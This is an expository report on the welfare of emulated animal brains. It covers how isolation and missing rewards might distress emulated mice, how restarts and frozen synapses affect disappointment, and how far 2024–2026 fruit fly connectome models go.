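Liu and colleagues also found that a mouse can tell it is alone mainly by the lack of touch. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a slotted divider, but not touch them, sought as much contact three days later as mice that had been entirely alone. Blind mice behaved like sighted ones. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth silenced more than 90% of the isolation neurons, and mice that did this 30 times then sought less contact.

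### Why blocking pain doesn't help

The isolation neurons respond to the absence of gentle touch and do not require a noxious signal. They are also deep in the brain, so a block in the skin or spinal nerves leaves them intact.

Crudely blocking pain could still alter the response, because some of the same nerve cells may carry both pain and social touch. Liu and colleagues bred mice without the sensory neurons that have Nav1.8, a sodium channel found in most pain-sensing neurons. After three days alone, these mice sought less contact than normal mice, though still more than before they were isolated. Normal mice whose sense of touch was temporarily dulled instead kept seeking contact for longer, as if it satisfied them less.

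An emulation would probably resemble the second group more closely, because its source brain developed with normal touch. If the builders delete a broad class of skin neurons to prevent pain, the emulated mouse may still want company but get less relief from it.

Sandberg's other suggestion, virtual painkillers, could work better here. A simulated opioid that acts in the brain might reduce separation distress as well as pain. The choice of receptor matters because researchers associate the kappa opioid receptor, which the review of partner loss also covers, with unpleasant states. Builders might also want to leave out the whole opioid system, reasoning that an animal without pain doesn't need it. Doing so would resemble giving a permanent dose of naloxone and could make every separation worse.

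### A group-housed mouse started alone

Suppose a laboratory scans a female mouse that has always lived with three sisters, then starts the emulation in a copy of her home cage, with food, water and bedding but no other mice. The emulation has no nociceptors. Nobody has built such an emulation, so the predictions below are extrapolations from the experiments on living mice.

The scanned mouse was recently with her sisters. In the emulation, their touch and warmth are missing from the first time step, and so is their smell unless the builders simulated it. Her reunion neurons should lose their input and stop firing, which allows the isolation neurons to fire. In living mice, the isolation neurons' activity rose as soon as isolation began, and more of them became active over the first few hours. If the model includes plasticity, the synapses onto her raphe dopamine neurons may be stronger after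 a day.

Staff then add a simulated sister. If she is only an image with a voice, the isolation neurons should stay active, judging by the mice behind the divider. If her body produces realistic touch, the neurons should quickly stop firing. The emulated mouse should seek a lot of contact at first and then gradually lose interest. When staff remove the sister, the neurons should become active again.

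| Test | If the readout follows social need | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a second copy among the sisters | Low from the start | As high as in the copy that is alone |
| Add food or an unfamiliar object | Little change | Falls as far as it does at a reunion |
| Add a sister behind a divider | Stays high | Falls to the level of a group-housed mouse |
| Add a sister she can touch | Falls quickly | Stays high after she has stopped seeking extra contact |
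| Silence the isolation neurons before a reunion | She seeks less contact | She seeks as much as before |

The second copy is the most useful control, because starting a simulation could disturb many neurons for reasons unrelated to company. In the fourth test, if the readout stays high and the mouse keeps seeking contact, the fault is probably in the simulated sister or the simulated skin. The readout itself is probably wrong only if it stays high while the mouse seems satisfied.

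Liu and colleagues did most of this work in the FVB mouse strain, which reacts strongly to isolation. Mice of the more moderate C57 strain had about as many isolation neurons, but these were less active. An alarm threshold set on FVB mice could therefore miss the same state in a C57 emulation.

The easiest remedy is to start the emulated mouse with a companion. The companion may not have to be a second emulation, whose own welfare would need protecting, since soft cloth substituted for much of a companion's effect in living mice. A scripted body with realistic fur might be enough for a mouse, though perhaps not for a bonded vole. Companions are riskier for males. Liu and colleagues used females because isolated males may fight or mate when they meet another mouse, so giving an emulated male a companion could end his isolation but expose him to defeat in a fight.

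### Losses that come with being an emulation

Some losses come from the modelling itself. An emulated brain may be given a body without the whiskers and tail it has spent its life using, and a missing limb also takes away some control over behaviour. Poorly simulated skin could be a more serious loss than it sounds, because a mouse that can't feel its companions may be lonely even when it is housed with them.

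Ordinary file management can also cause losses. If a laboratory runs a bonded pair of emulated voles and deletes the female to save computing power, the male loses his partner. If staff pause her while he keeps running, he is without her until she resumes. At 100 times real speed, a 12-hour overnight pause means 50 days without her. If staff make 100 copies of him and only one of her, 99 of the copies start out bereaved. Copying, pausing and restoring the two together would avoid most of these losses.

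For a human emulation, all of NIMH's examples of loss could apply on the first day. The emulated person remembers a home, a job, a body and perhaps a marriage. If the original is still alive, the original still has all of these. The husband or wife is still living with the original, who remembers the wedding just as well as the emulation does. No animal experiment closely resembles this situation. If staff restart the emulation from its first snapshot every morning, the person has to learn of these losses again each time.

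Researchers could ask an emulated person about loss, but they would first need to change the existing measures. The NIMH matrix counts poor sleep, lost appetite and low libido as signs of loss, and an emulation without a simulated body could show all three regardless of how it felt. Asking whether it misses people or places, or whether it has hope for the future, would be more informative.

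## Frustrative nonreward: expected rewards that do not come

An empty food dish can cause either loss or frustration. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of research, separates the two by what the animal expected. Unlike loss, frustrative nonreward requires that the animal predicted a reward that then turned out to be missing, smaller than predicted, late or out of reach. A mouse that has eaten from the dish every day has reason to be frustrated when it is empty, unlike a mouse that has never seen it before.

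Edward Tolman's laboratory produced some of the first evidence of frustrative nonreward in 1928. Monkeys that expected a piece of banana but found lettuce rejected the lettuce, which they would normally eat, and became aggressive towards the experimenter, although nothing had hurt them.

### Running faster after an empty box

In 1952 the psychologists Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel tested how a missing reward affects an animal's next action. Rats ran down one runway to a box of food, then down a second runway to another box. Once the rats had learned this routine, the researchers sometimes left the first box empty. The rats then ran the second runway faster than they did after finding food. Amsel concluded that frustration adds to an animal's motivation.

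But food may have slowed the rats down, rather than frustration speeding them up. *Avian Emotions* describes this as a major problem in interpreting such results. Green and colleagues report a later experiment that varied the delay between the two halves of a similar task. With a delay of 2 seconds, the animals responded faster after a missing reward than after food. As the delay grew to 20 seconds, the difference disappeared because responses became slower after omission and faster after food. Both frustration and feeding therefore seem to contribute. A monitor that compares an emulation's speed after omission only with its speed after food would overstate frustration, so it also needs trials in which the animal expected no reward.

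Stress hormones may be necessary for this kind of speeding up. Rats that have learned to expect food after a signal respond more vigorously when the food first stops coming, but rats without adrenal glands do not. An emulation that leaves out these hormones might not show the effect either, whatever else is happening in its brain.

### Weak sucrose after strong

Frustration can also make an animal do less. In 1942 Leo Crespi reduced the food at the end of a runway, and his rats slowed until they ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small amount. Researchers call this successive negative contrast. The usual test now uses sugar water. Rats get 32% sucrose for five minutes a day for ten days, and then 4% sucrose. They drink less of the weak solution than rats that have never had anything stronger, and take several days to catch up.

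Both groups have the same bottle in front of them but differ in what they learned earlier. Someone who inspected only an emulation's current surroundings would therefore find nothing wrong.

Removing nociception should leave the trigger for this reaction intact, because the test involves no painful stimulus. It would remove something that makes the reaction worse, though, since injecting an irritant into a rat's paw increases the contrast. Switching rats to weak sucrose also makes them less sensitive to pain.

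The main difficulty with a mouse emulation is that the standard test may not work in mice. In *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, Daniel (2025) gave 64 mice one of several sucrose solutions and then switched some of them to a weaker one. The switched mice never drank significantly less than mice that had always had the weaker solution, and on two days they drank more. Mice may dislike very strong sucrose, or need longer than five minutes a day to react. A mouse emulation that doesn't drink less after the switch could therefore still be capable of frustration.

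Daniel considers another task more promising. Thirsty mice run back and forth along a runway for water, which they get every time for three days, then half the time, then a fifth of the time. The mice run faster when rewards become unreliable, and are more active and aggressive in tests immediately afterwards. Green and colleagues describe similar results in mice whose anxiety-like behaviour and sociability did not change, so a monitor built for potential threat could miss this state.

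### What anxiety drugs do

If contrast is partly emotional, a drug that reduces anxiety should weaken it. The tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide does so on the second day of weak sucrose but not on the first. *Chlordiazepoxide and the determinants of negative contrast* (Flaherty, Grigson and Rowan, 1986) found that the drug works only after the rat has experienced the new solution for about five minutes. Similarly, the stress hormone corticosterone rises on the second day but not the first.

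One explanation is that the rat is mainly surprised at first. The next day, on this view, hunger draws it towards the bottle while the memory of disappointment keeps it away, and the drug relieves this conflict. Reducing the rats' hunger can eliminate the contrast, which is consistent with this explanation.

This matters when a laboratory tests a readout with a simulated drug. If the laboratory restarts an emulated rat from a snapshot taken before the switch and runs it for only five minutes, the rat never gets past its first exposure. The drug will appear to do nothing, and staff may wrongly reject a good readout.

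Results with other drugs are less consistent. Phelps, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopharmacological characterisation of the successive negative contrast effect in rats*, trained two groups of 12 rats to poke their noses into a hole for four food pellets, then sometimes gave them only one. The rats became slower to respond, a contrast effect that diazepam reduced in one group but not clearly in the other. Neither buspirone, which also relieves anxiety, nor FG-7142, which induces it, had a specific effect. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, weakened the contrast effect, and a dopamine blocker strengthened it. Frustration therefore overlaps with anxiety but probably also depends on dopamine.

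### The brain's signal for a missing reward

Dopamine comes in because many dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the standard formula for this difference, the reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received when the animal moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V$ is the future reward it predicts from each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a mouse has pressed a lever and expects food worth 1. The food doesn't come and the trial ends, so $r$ and $V(s')$ are both 0 and $\delta$ is −1.

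Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2007), in *Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons*, looked for the source of this signal in two monkeys. On each trial a target appeared at random on the left or right, and the monkey had to look at it. Looking at targets on one side earned a drink for 24 trials, then the rewarded side switched without warning. The researchers recorded from 62 dopamine neurons and from 49 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small structure near the thalamus.

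Forty-three of the habenula neurons responded differently depending on whether the target meant a reward. Most of these fired more when it meant no reward, while the dopamine neurons fired less. On the first trial after a switch, the habenula neurons responded strongly when the drink the monkeys expected didn't come. This response shrank rapidly as the monkeys learned the new rule, and the neurons responded to the target instead.

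The habenula also responded to bad news before the dopamine neurons did. Briefly stimulating the habenula inhibited 18 of the 22 dopamine neurons tested, but stimulating an area of the thalamus about a millimetre away had no effect. This is good evidence that the habenula can cause the fall in dopamine activity, though not that it is the only cause. The match with prediction error was imperfect, because a small response to missing drinks remained after the monkeys had learned to expect none.

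The habenula responds to more than missing rewards. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2008), *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*, found that cues predicting punishment also excited it. A review, Sosa, Mata-Luévanos and Buenrostro-Jáuregui (2021), *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Inhibitory Learning from Reward Omission*, reports that aversive stimuli themselves do too.

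*Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* reports that some dopamine neurons in rats fire more when an expected reward fails to arrive. Stimulating their connections to the nucleus accumbens at those moments made rats keep trying even after the rewards had stopped for good. An average over all dopamine neurons could therefore hide a response to a missing reward, because increased firing in these neurons could cancel out decreased firing in others.

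### Whether a prediction error is distressing

Negative prediction errors are an ordinary part of learning, and someone may hardly notice a small one, such as when a bus comes a minute late. Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, distinguishes liking from learning. After training, dopamine neurons respond to the cue that predicts food, but most of the pleasure comes from eating the food. He therefore locates pleasure in the reward $r$ and treats the prediction error $\delta$ as a teaching signal. The same reasoning suggests that a negative $\delta$ need not be unpleasant.

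His argument about the zero point of welfare supports this. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best for an agent with a fixed lifespan. It doesn't change the prediction errors either, once the agent has learned the new values. If we add 100 to every reward in the lever example, the mouse expects 101 and gets 100, so $\delta$ is still −1. A mouse that goes hungry can therefore have the same $\delta$ as one whose feast is slightly smaller than usual.

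Tomasik nevertheless thinks that today's reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward, deserve a very small amount of moral concern. He considers the objection that our own brains contain many systems at least as complex, which we don't experience as conscious. He replies that such a system might be conscious to itself without influencing the parts of the brain that speak and remember. If he is right, the same is true of many circuits in any emulation, so his argument gives no special reason to worry about missing rewards.

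The stronger case for concern comes from frustration's other effects in animals. Tomasik suggests that a negative experience may be one that an agent tries to escape and to have less of in future, though he admits that seeking and avoiding are hard to separate. Frustrated rats fit this description fairly well. Green and colleagues report that reward omission makes rats try to escape and activates their stress-hormone system. Temporarily inactivating part of the amygdala disrupts the contrast effect. Rats also drank more alcohol after a switch to weak sucrose, and later showed less anxiety than rats that had only water. This looks like self-medication, although frustration might instead make rats seek stimulation. People describe the state as unpleasant, and in one experiment those whose hearts sped up most after a missing reward reported more negative emotion.

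*Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* notes that some researchers dispute the emotional interpretation of contrast. But learning alone does not easily explain the combination of escape, stress hormones and drug effects. In an emulation, $\delta$ is best treated as a record of the trigger, and evidence of distress has to come from elsewhere in the brain or from behaviour. An emulation that includes the amygdala and stress hormones gives much more reason for concern than a program that only calculates $\delta$.

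### When the expectation cannot fall

Living animals usually stop expecting a reward that never comes. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that the dip in dopamine activity in rats was largest just after a reward disappeared and shrank as the rats learned. An emulation may be unable to make this adjustment.

Take the mouse that expects food worth 1 from a lever that no longer delivers anything. After each press, it updates its expectation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error,

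$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\delta$$

With no reward, $\delta$ equals $-V_{\text{old}}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, each omission therefore leaves 90% of the previous expectation, and after $n$ omissions

$$V_n = 0.9^n$$

The expectation drops below 0.1 after 22 omissions. The total shortfall is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$, which approaches 10 but never exceeds it, however often the mouse presses the lever.

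If the emulation's synapses are frozen, the expectation may stay at 1. The same happens if staff restart the emulation from the same snapshot before every trial. Each omitted reward then produces a shortfall of 1, so 1,000 trials give a total of 1,000. The table also shows the total for restarts after every ten trials.

| Omissions | Expectation left, with learning | Total shortfall, with learning | Total, restarting every 10 trials | Total, expectation fixed |
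|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 22 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 65 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 651 | 1,000 |

The hundredfold difference in the last row depends on a constant learning rate, a single-step task, and counting every unit of shortfall equally. A slower learner accumulates more shortfall because the total approaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 at a learning rate of 0.01.

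The calculation also assumes that the reward never returns. If the lever delivers the reward at random half the time, the expectation settles at about 0.5 and each omission falls short by about 0.5. Over 1,000 trials, these shortfalls total roughly 250, and learning can't reduce them. On this measure, an unreliable lever is much worse than one that never delivers a reward again. The measure probably exaggerates the difference, since the unreliable lever also provides 500 pleasant surprises. Rats trained with unpredictable rewards also react less to a later switch to weak sucrose. Amsel proposed that they had learned to associate the anticipation of frustration with eventual success.

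Some expectations don't depend on changes in synapses. A brain can probably keep track of the last few unrewarded attempts in ongoing neural activity, as it might hold a telephone number in mind. An emulation with frozen synapses could then lower its expectation during a run, so 1,000 is an upper limit in that case. The lowered expectation would not survive a restart, because the snapshot restores the earlier activity too.

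An emulation restarted 1,000 times also has no memory of its earlier runs, so it experiences each disappointment as if it were the first. *Effect of chlordiazepoxide on the response to repeated reductions in sucrose concentration* reports that the contrast effect shrank when rats went through the same switch eight times. Restarted copies would never get this relief. But they might also never become frustrated in NIMH's sense, which requires repeated or sustained efforts. A run with a single omitted reward might contain only a prediction error. The worst case is a snapshot taken after a long series of failures, because every copy would start out frustrated.

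Forgetting the disappointments doesn't make them harmless. Tomasik gives the example of patients sedated with midazolam for endoscopy, some of whom moan, scream or struggle during the procedure and remember none of it afterwards. He argues that blocking someone's memory wouldn't make it acceptable to hurt them, and the same should apply to distress that a restart erases.

### Designing trials without repeated disappointment

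The simplest precaution is to deliver the rewards the emulation expects. If an experiment requires withholding a reward, staff can leave plasticity on and run one copy until it no longer expects the reward, then take a new snapshot for later trials. This won't work if the experiment is about the first disappointment, and the main remedy is then to run fewer copies.

If a laboratory freezes an emulation's synapses to prevent lasting effects of chronic stress, it should remove the cues that signal food, such as the tone or the lever. An emulation with frozen synapses gets nearly all its long-term expectations from the source animal, so a feeder that the animal never learned to use should cause little disappointment.

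Tomasik recommends training artificial agents with rewards instead of punishments. This should prevent some fear and pain, but it also teaches the agents to expect rewards that may later not come.

Software can also withhold rewards by accident. If an emulation runs at 100 times real speed and the feeder program takes half a second to respond, the food arrives 50 simulated seconds late. A pellet can appear on time but have no taste because the simulated tongue is faulty. An emulation that receives no fullness signals from its stomach might stay hungry however much it eats, and hunger tends to increase frustration.

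If something has to fail, it is better for it to fail early. Green and colleagues describe experiments in which an obstacle frustrated people more when they were close to the reward or had already worked hard for it, and they also pressed harder afterwards. A lever that is visibly broken from the start should therefore be less frustrating than one that jams on the last of 50 presses.

### Readouts and a log of promised rewards

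Habenula activity at the moment a reward is due is the most direct readout of frustrative nonreward. Software can compare it with activity at the same point in trials where no reward was due. The monitor should also measure the response to cues, because the signal shifts to them with learning. It needs the threat log as well, because a cue for punishment can excite the same neurons. NIMH's 2011 list of circuits for this construct includes the amygdala, septum and striatum but not the habenula, so a monitor built only from that list would lack this readout.

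Vigour is easier to measure. Rats hold a lever down for longer when it stops delivering a reward, much as people do with the buttons of a failing remote control. In *Individual Differences in Frustrative Nonreward Behavior for Sucrose in Rats Predict Motivation* (Vasquez, Shah and colleagues, 2021), each rat's level of frustrated behaviour was consistent from one session to the next. Staff could therefore measure the source animal before the scan and use its results as the baseline for the emulation.

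A lack of vigour is weak evidence that an emulation is not frustrated, because frustrated animals may first try harder, then search elsewhere, and finally give up, sometimes in a state like learned helplessness. In one experiment, adolescents with depression pressed a malfunctioning button fewer times than other adolescents.

Aggression is the only behaviour listed in NIMH's 2011 entry for frustrative nonreward. Pigeons attacked a live or stuffed pigeon when their food stopped coming, and squirrels bit a box that no longer opened. But dominant male rats became less aggressive towards a familiar rival after water replaced their strong sucrose solution. A monitor should look for both increases and decreases in aggression. An emulated mouse that lives alone has nobody to attack, and giving it a second emulation as a target could harm both. Bites at the feeder, or attacks on a scripted dummy,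 would be safer to measure.

All three readouts depend on knowing when a reward was due, so the laboratory needs a log of expected and delivered rewards. For each cue, the log should record the reward that usually followed it, the reward that came this time, the delay and the effort the emulation had made. If a tone has always been followed by four pellets and one arrives, the shortfall is three. Staff should measure delivery where taste signals enter the brain, because a pellet that the emulation can't taste is a missing reward even if the feeder worked. Each copy's log must include the log of the snapshot it was made from, along with what the source animal had learned before the scan. The animal's keepers have to supply that earlier history, because they may be the only people who know, for example, that it got a sunflower seed every evening at six.

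## Which constructs apply to fly models and to a future mouse emulation

Nobody has built an emulated mouse yet, so nobody has had to keep such a log for one. As of late 2026, the closest models copy the nervous system of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Living flies show behaviour that at least loosely resembles each of the five constructs, so it is worth asking which of them a fly model could have.

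### The fly models of 2024 to 2026

Most of these models start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of a female fly's brain into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same two equations,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

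where $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $g$ is the input it has received, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike then changes $g$ in the neurons it connects to, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards or downwards depending on whether the cell is excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers tuned only the 0.275 and took the other constants from earlier work.

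With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses onto it are active at the same moment. After a tenth of a second, less than 2% of an input's peak effect remains. The neurons never fire spontaneously, so the model is inactive until someone stimulates it. Even strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing cells on one side activates only 455 neurons.

This simple model predicts feeding surprisingly well. In living flies, the team switched on 106 cell types one at a time and watched whether the fly extended part of its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart. The model was right for 101 of them, although predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment. In the model, sugar activated a feeding motor neuron in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with randomly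 shuffled connection strengths, which is more convincing evidence.

These tests concerned feeding and grooming, not fear. The model also leaves out much that matters for the five constructs, including neuropeptides (slow chemical messengers), internal states such as hunger, and differences between receptors. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever a circuit depends on constant inhibition or on neuromodulation, in which slower chemical signals change how neurons respond.

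In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this model controlling a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes it to controllers trained to imitate a fly's movements. Two types of descending neuron control steering and another controls forward speed, whereas a living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and acknowledges that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

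The female brain map stops at the neck. Most signals about damage to a fly's body enter through the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, so these models lost most of their nociception by accident. Newer maps include the cord. One appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, and The Transmitter's article about it, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, quotes the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson describing earlier connectomes as "kind of a brain in a vat". In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) point out in *A connectomics milestone* that this map links sight, smell and hearing to motor outputs. A model built from it could include pain pathways that the 2024 model lacked.

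The male map is free to download, and programmers began connecting it to video games within days. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) lists demonstrations that include playing Minecraft, parallel parking and cutting doner kebab. In software engineer Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom, each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells called PPL101, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In living flies, these cells carry a punishment signal used in learning.

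PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that the pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to one output neuron of the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. Wormuth says he has no evidence that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests for conditioning. In his next project, the model traded bitcoin, starting with 100 dollars, and had gained one dollar after a day. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) reports that profits activate fifteen reward neurons and losses activate two neurons for unpleasant stimuli.

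### Why lifelike movement is weak evidence

After the March video, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body's controllers already contain the routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model merely switches them on. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

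The group adds that the demonstration combined two separate brain models. The visual model learned its task through training and doesn't describe any particular fly. The foundation wants builders to compare a model's internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. It also wants them to ask whether an "upload" carries an individual's memories.

In a more vivid example from a rival experiment, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. Their paper, *The digital sphinx*, describes a worm network with fixed connections taken from the nematode *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The researchers trained a second network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the combined model walked.

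In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says that any random network connected to the body the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agrees and says it is fair to call Eon's fly less than a full copy.

The sphinx shows that training between brain and body can compensate for having the wrong brain. It doesn't show that fly wiring is irrelevant, since shuffling the wiring almost always stopped the feeding response in the 2024 model. Some later work tries to avoid such training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from an untrained model, while *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that reflexes survive a switch to engineered actuators but that coordination needs stand-ins.

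Anyone monitoring an emulation through its behaviour could therefore infer fear that is absent or miss signs of it in the brain. A well-trained body might flee convincingly with nothing like fear in the brain. In Eon's fly, an escape signal could already go unseen. Signals of a looming object activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon Systems has not yet implemented escape in the body, so the virtual fly could keep eating while the model issues an escape command.

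### What living flies show

David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, proposed a way to study emotion in animals that can't report it. *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (2014) names the four features that Kunwar and colleagues looked for in mice: scalability (a stronger trigger produces a stronger state), persistence, valence and generalisation across many kinds of behaviour. Anderson and Adolphs treat conscious feeling as a separate matter, so a fly could have a state with all four features without feeling anything.

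The best evidence concerns **acute threat**. Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus*, repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster and hopped, and some froze. Flies that were feeding left their food and stayed away for a time after the shadows stopped, and they stayed away longer after more shadows. These responses cover all four features reasonably well, and none of them requires pain.

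The evidence for **potential threat** comes from flies' habit of staying near walls, as mice do. Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors*, altered GABA receptors and serotonin signalling in flies and also exposed flies to stress. Wall-following changed in the directions that rodent studies of anxiety would predict. A fly might follow a wall simply to find a way out, so the drug and gene effects are more persuasive than the wall-following alone.

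*Flies Cope with Uncontrollable Stress by Learned Helplessness* (Yang, Bertolucci and colleagues, 2013) used a design like Seligman and Maier's experiment with dogs. One fly was heated whenever it stopped walking, and could end the heat by moving. Its partner got the same heat regardless of what it did. The partner stopped responding to the heat, walked more slowly and rested more. This experiment is the closest match in flies to **sustained threat**, but a poor one, because the exposure was far shorter than the weeks that NIMH requires. It is also the only one of the five experiments where removing nociception might eliminate the trigger, since strong heat damages tissue.

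The evidence for **loss** comes from isolating flies. In *Chronic social isolation signals starvation and reduces sleep in Drosophila*, Li and colleagues (2021) found that flies kept alone for about a week slept less and ate more, even though they always had food. A short period alone didn't have this effect. But when the researchers activated certain peptide-releasing neurons, briefly isolated flies behaved as if they had been alone for much longer. The state persists and affects at least two behaviours. It is less clear whether the state is negative for the fly, and nothing in the experiment suggests that flies miss particular companions.

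**Frustrative nonreward** is the hardest construct to establish. In *Sexual Deprivation Increases Ethanol Intake in Drosophila*, Shohat-Ophir, Kaun and colleagues (2012) put males with females that had already mated and rejected them. These males later preferred food containing alcohol more strongly than mated males did. They also had less neuropeptide F, a chemical messenger in the fly's reward system, and activating the neurons that release it was rewarding in itself. The paper's comparisons pointed to the lack of mating, more than the rejection, as the main cause. NIMH's construct requires sustained efforts that fail, so the result may fit loss or simple deprivation better, despite its resemblance to the rats that drank alcohol after a switch to weak sucrose.

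The four features are stronger evidence in a living fly than in a model. A programmer could give the Doom fly scalability and persistence in a few lines of code, by adding a number that rises with each hit, fades over a minute and makes the fly move faster. In a model, the features count as evidence only if they emerge from mechanisms copied from the animal.

### What a model must include

The table compares the fly experiments with published descriptions of the models. Hundreds of demonstrations are online, so someone may have added a missing part without publicising it.

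| Construct | Evidence in living flies | What a model must include | In the 2026 models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute threat | Lasting agitation after passing shadows | Vision, escape neurons, and loops or slow chemistry to maintain the state | Vision and escape neurons, but no reported lasting state |
| Potential threat | Wall-following that changes with stress and with GABA and serotonin signalling | A body in an arena, separate receptor types, neuromodulation | Bodies only |
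| Sustained threat | Giving up after uncontrollable heat | A temperature sense, the effects of the fly's own actions, plasticity or lasting chemical changes | Plasticity in a few, but no reported helplessness |
| Loss | Less sleep and more eating after long isolation | Other flies to sense, neuropeptides, sleep and hunger, baseline firing | Not reported |
| Frustrative nonreward | More alcohol intake after failing to mate | A learned expectation of reward, a signal when it fails to come, neuropeptide F | Some learning, but no reported omission signal |

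Plasticity is the entry most likely to change. Besides the Doom project, *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) reports a fly model that learns about smells. The basic 2024 model and Eon's fly have no comparable learning.

The lack of baseline firing causes one of the 2024 model's failures. In living flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis. Phantom connects to an inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, a neuron that drives the feeding muscles. Shiu and colleagues think Phantom silences Scapula, which lets Roundup fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

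Loss and frustrative nonreward probably depend on the same kind of release, because their triggers are absences. In mice, isolation neurons become active when the reunion neurons stop inhibiting them. In monkeys, most dopamine neurons signal a missing drink by firing less than usual, which a neuron that starts at zero can't do. A model whose neurons start at zero can react to a shadow appearing, but it may be unable to react to a missing companion or reward. Constant sensory input, such as the picture in a video game, could keep some neurons active enough to make these reactions possible, so builders would have to check whether it does.

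Of the NIMH constructs, today's fly models come closest to having acute threat. They have the pathway from a looming object to an escape command, though perhaps not the agitation that follows. The effect of an input on a single neuron fades far too quickly to maintain that state, but neurons connected in a loop can keep each other active. A similar model has reproduced the fly's internal compass using such loops, so lasting arousal is possible even without slow chemical processes. A builder could test for lasting arousal by presenting ten shadows and measuring how long activity continues after the last one.

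The PPL101 pulse in the Doom project punishes the model without any nociception, much as direct stimulation of the hypothalamus replaced electric shocks in mice. So far, its only reported effect is to change connection strengths. If a builder later adds neuromodulation, the same pulse could alter the whole brain's activity for minutes, and the builder might not think to remove it.

### A mouse within two years?

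Eon's next target is a mouse. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reported in April 2026 that the company expects to simulate a mouse connectome of about 70 million neurons within two years. Wright calls this ambitious "to put it mildly" and notes that researchers took nine years to map just the visual system of a mouse brain, finishing in 2025.

The labor of checking the map is another reason for doubt. According to PlayGround.ru, proofreading the male fly connectome took 44 person-years. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons, so the same effort per neuron would take more than 18,000 person-years. Software will reduce that, but mouse neurons are also larger and have more complicated shapes. Januszewski and Jain describe an upcoming map of a larval zebrafish brain but mention only a portion of the mouse brain, so the first emulated vertebrate may well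 be a fish.

A wiring diagram may also reveal less about a mouse than about a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that fly brains are highly similar across individuals and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while learning shapes much more of the function of mammalian cortex. Copying what a mouse has learned requires the strengths of its synapses, but a connectome mostly gives their number.

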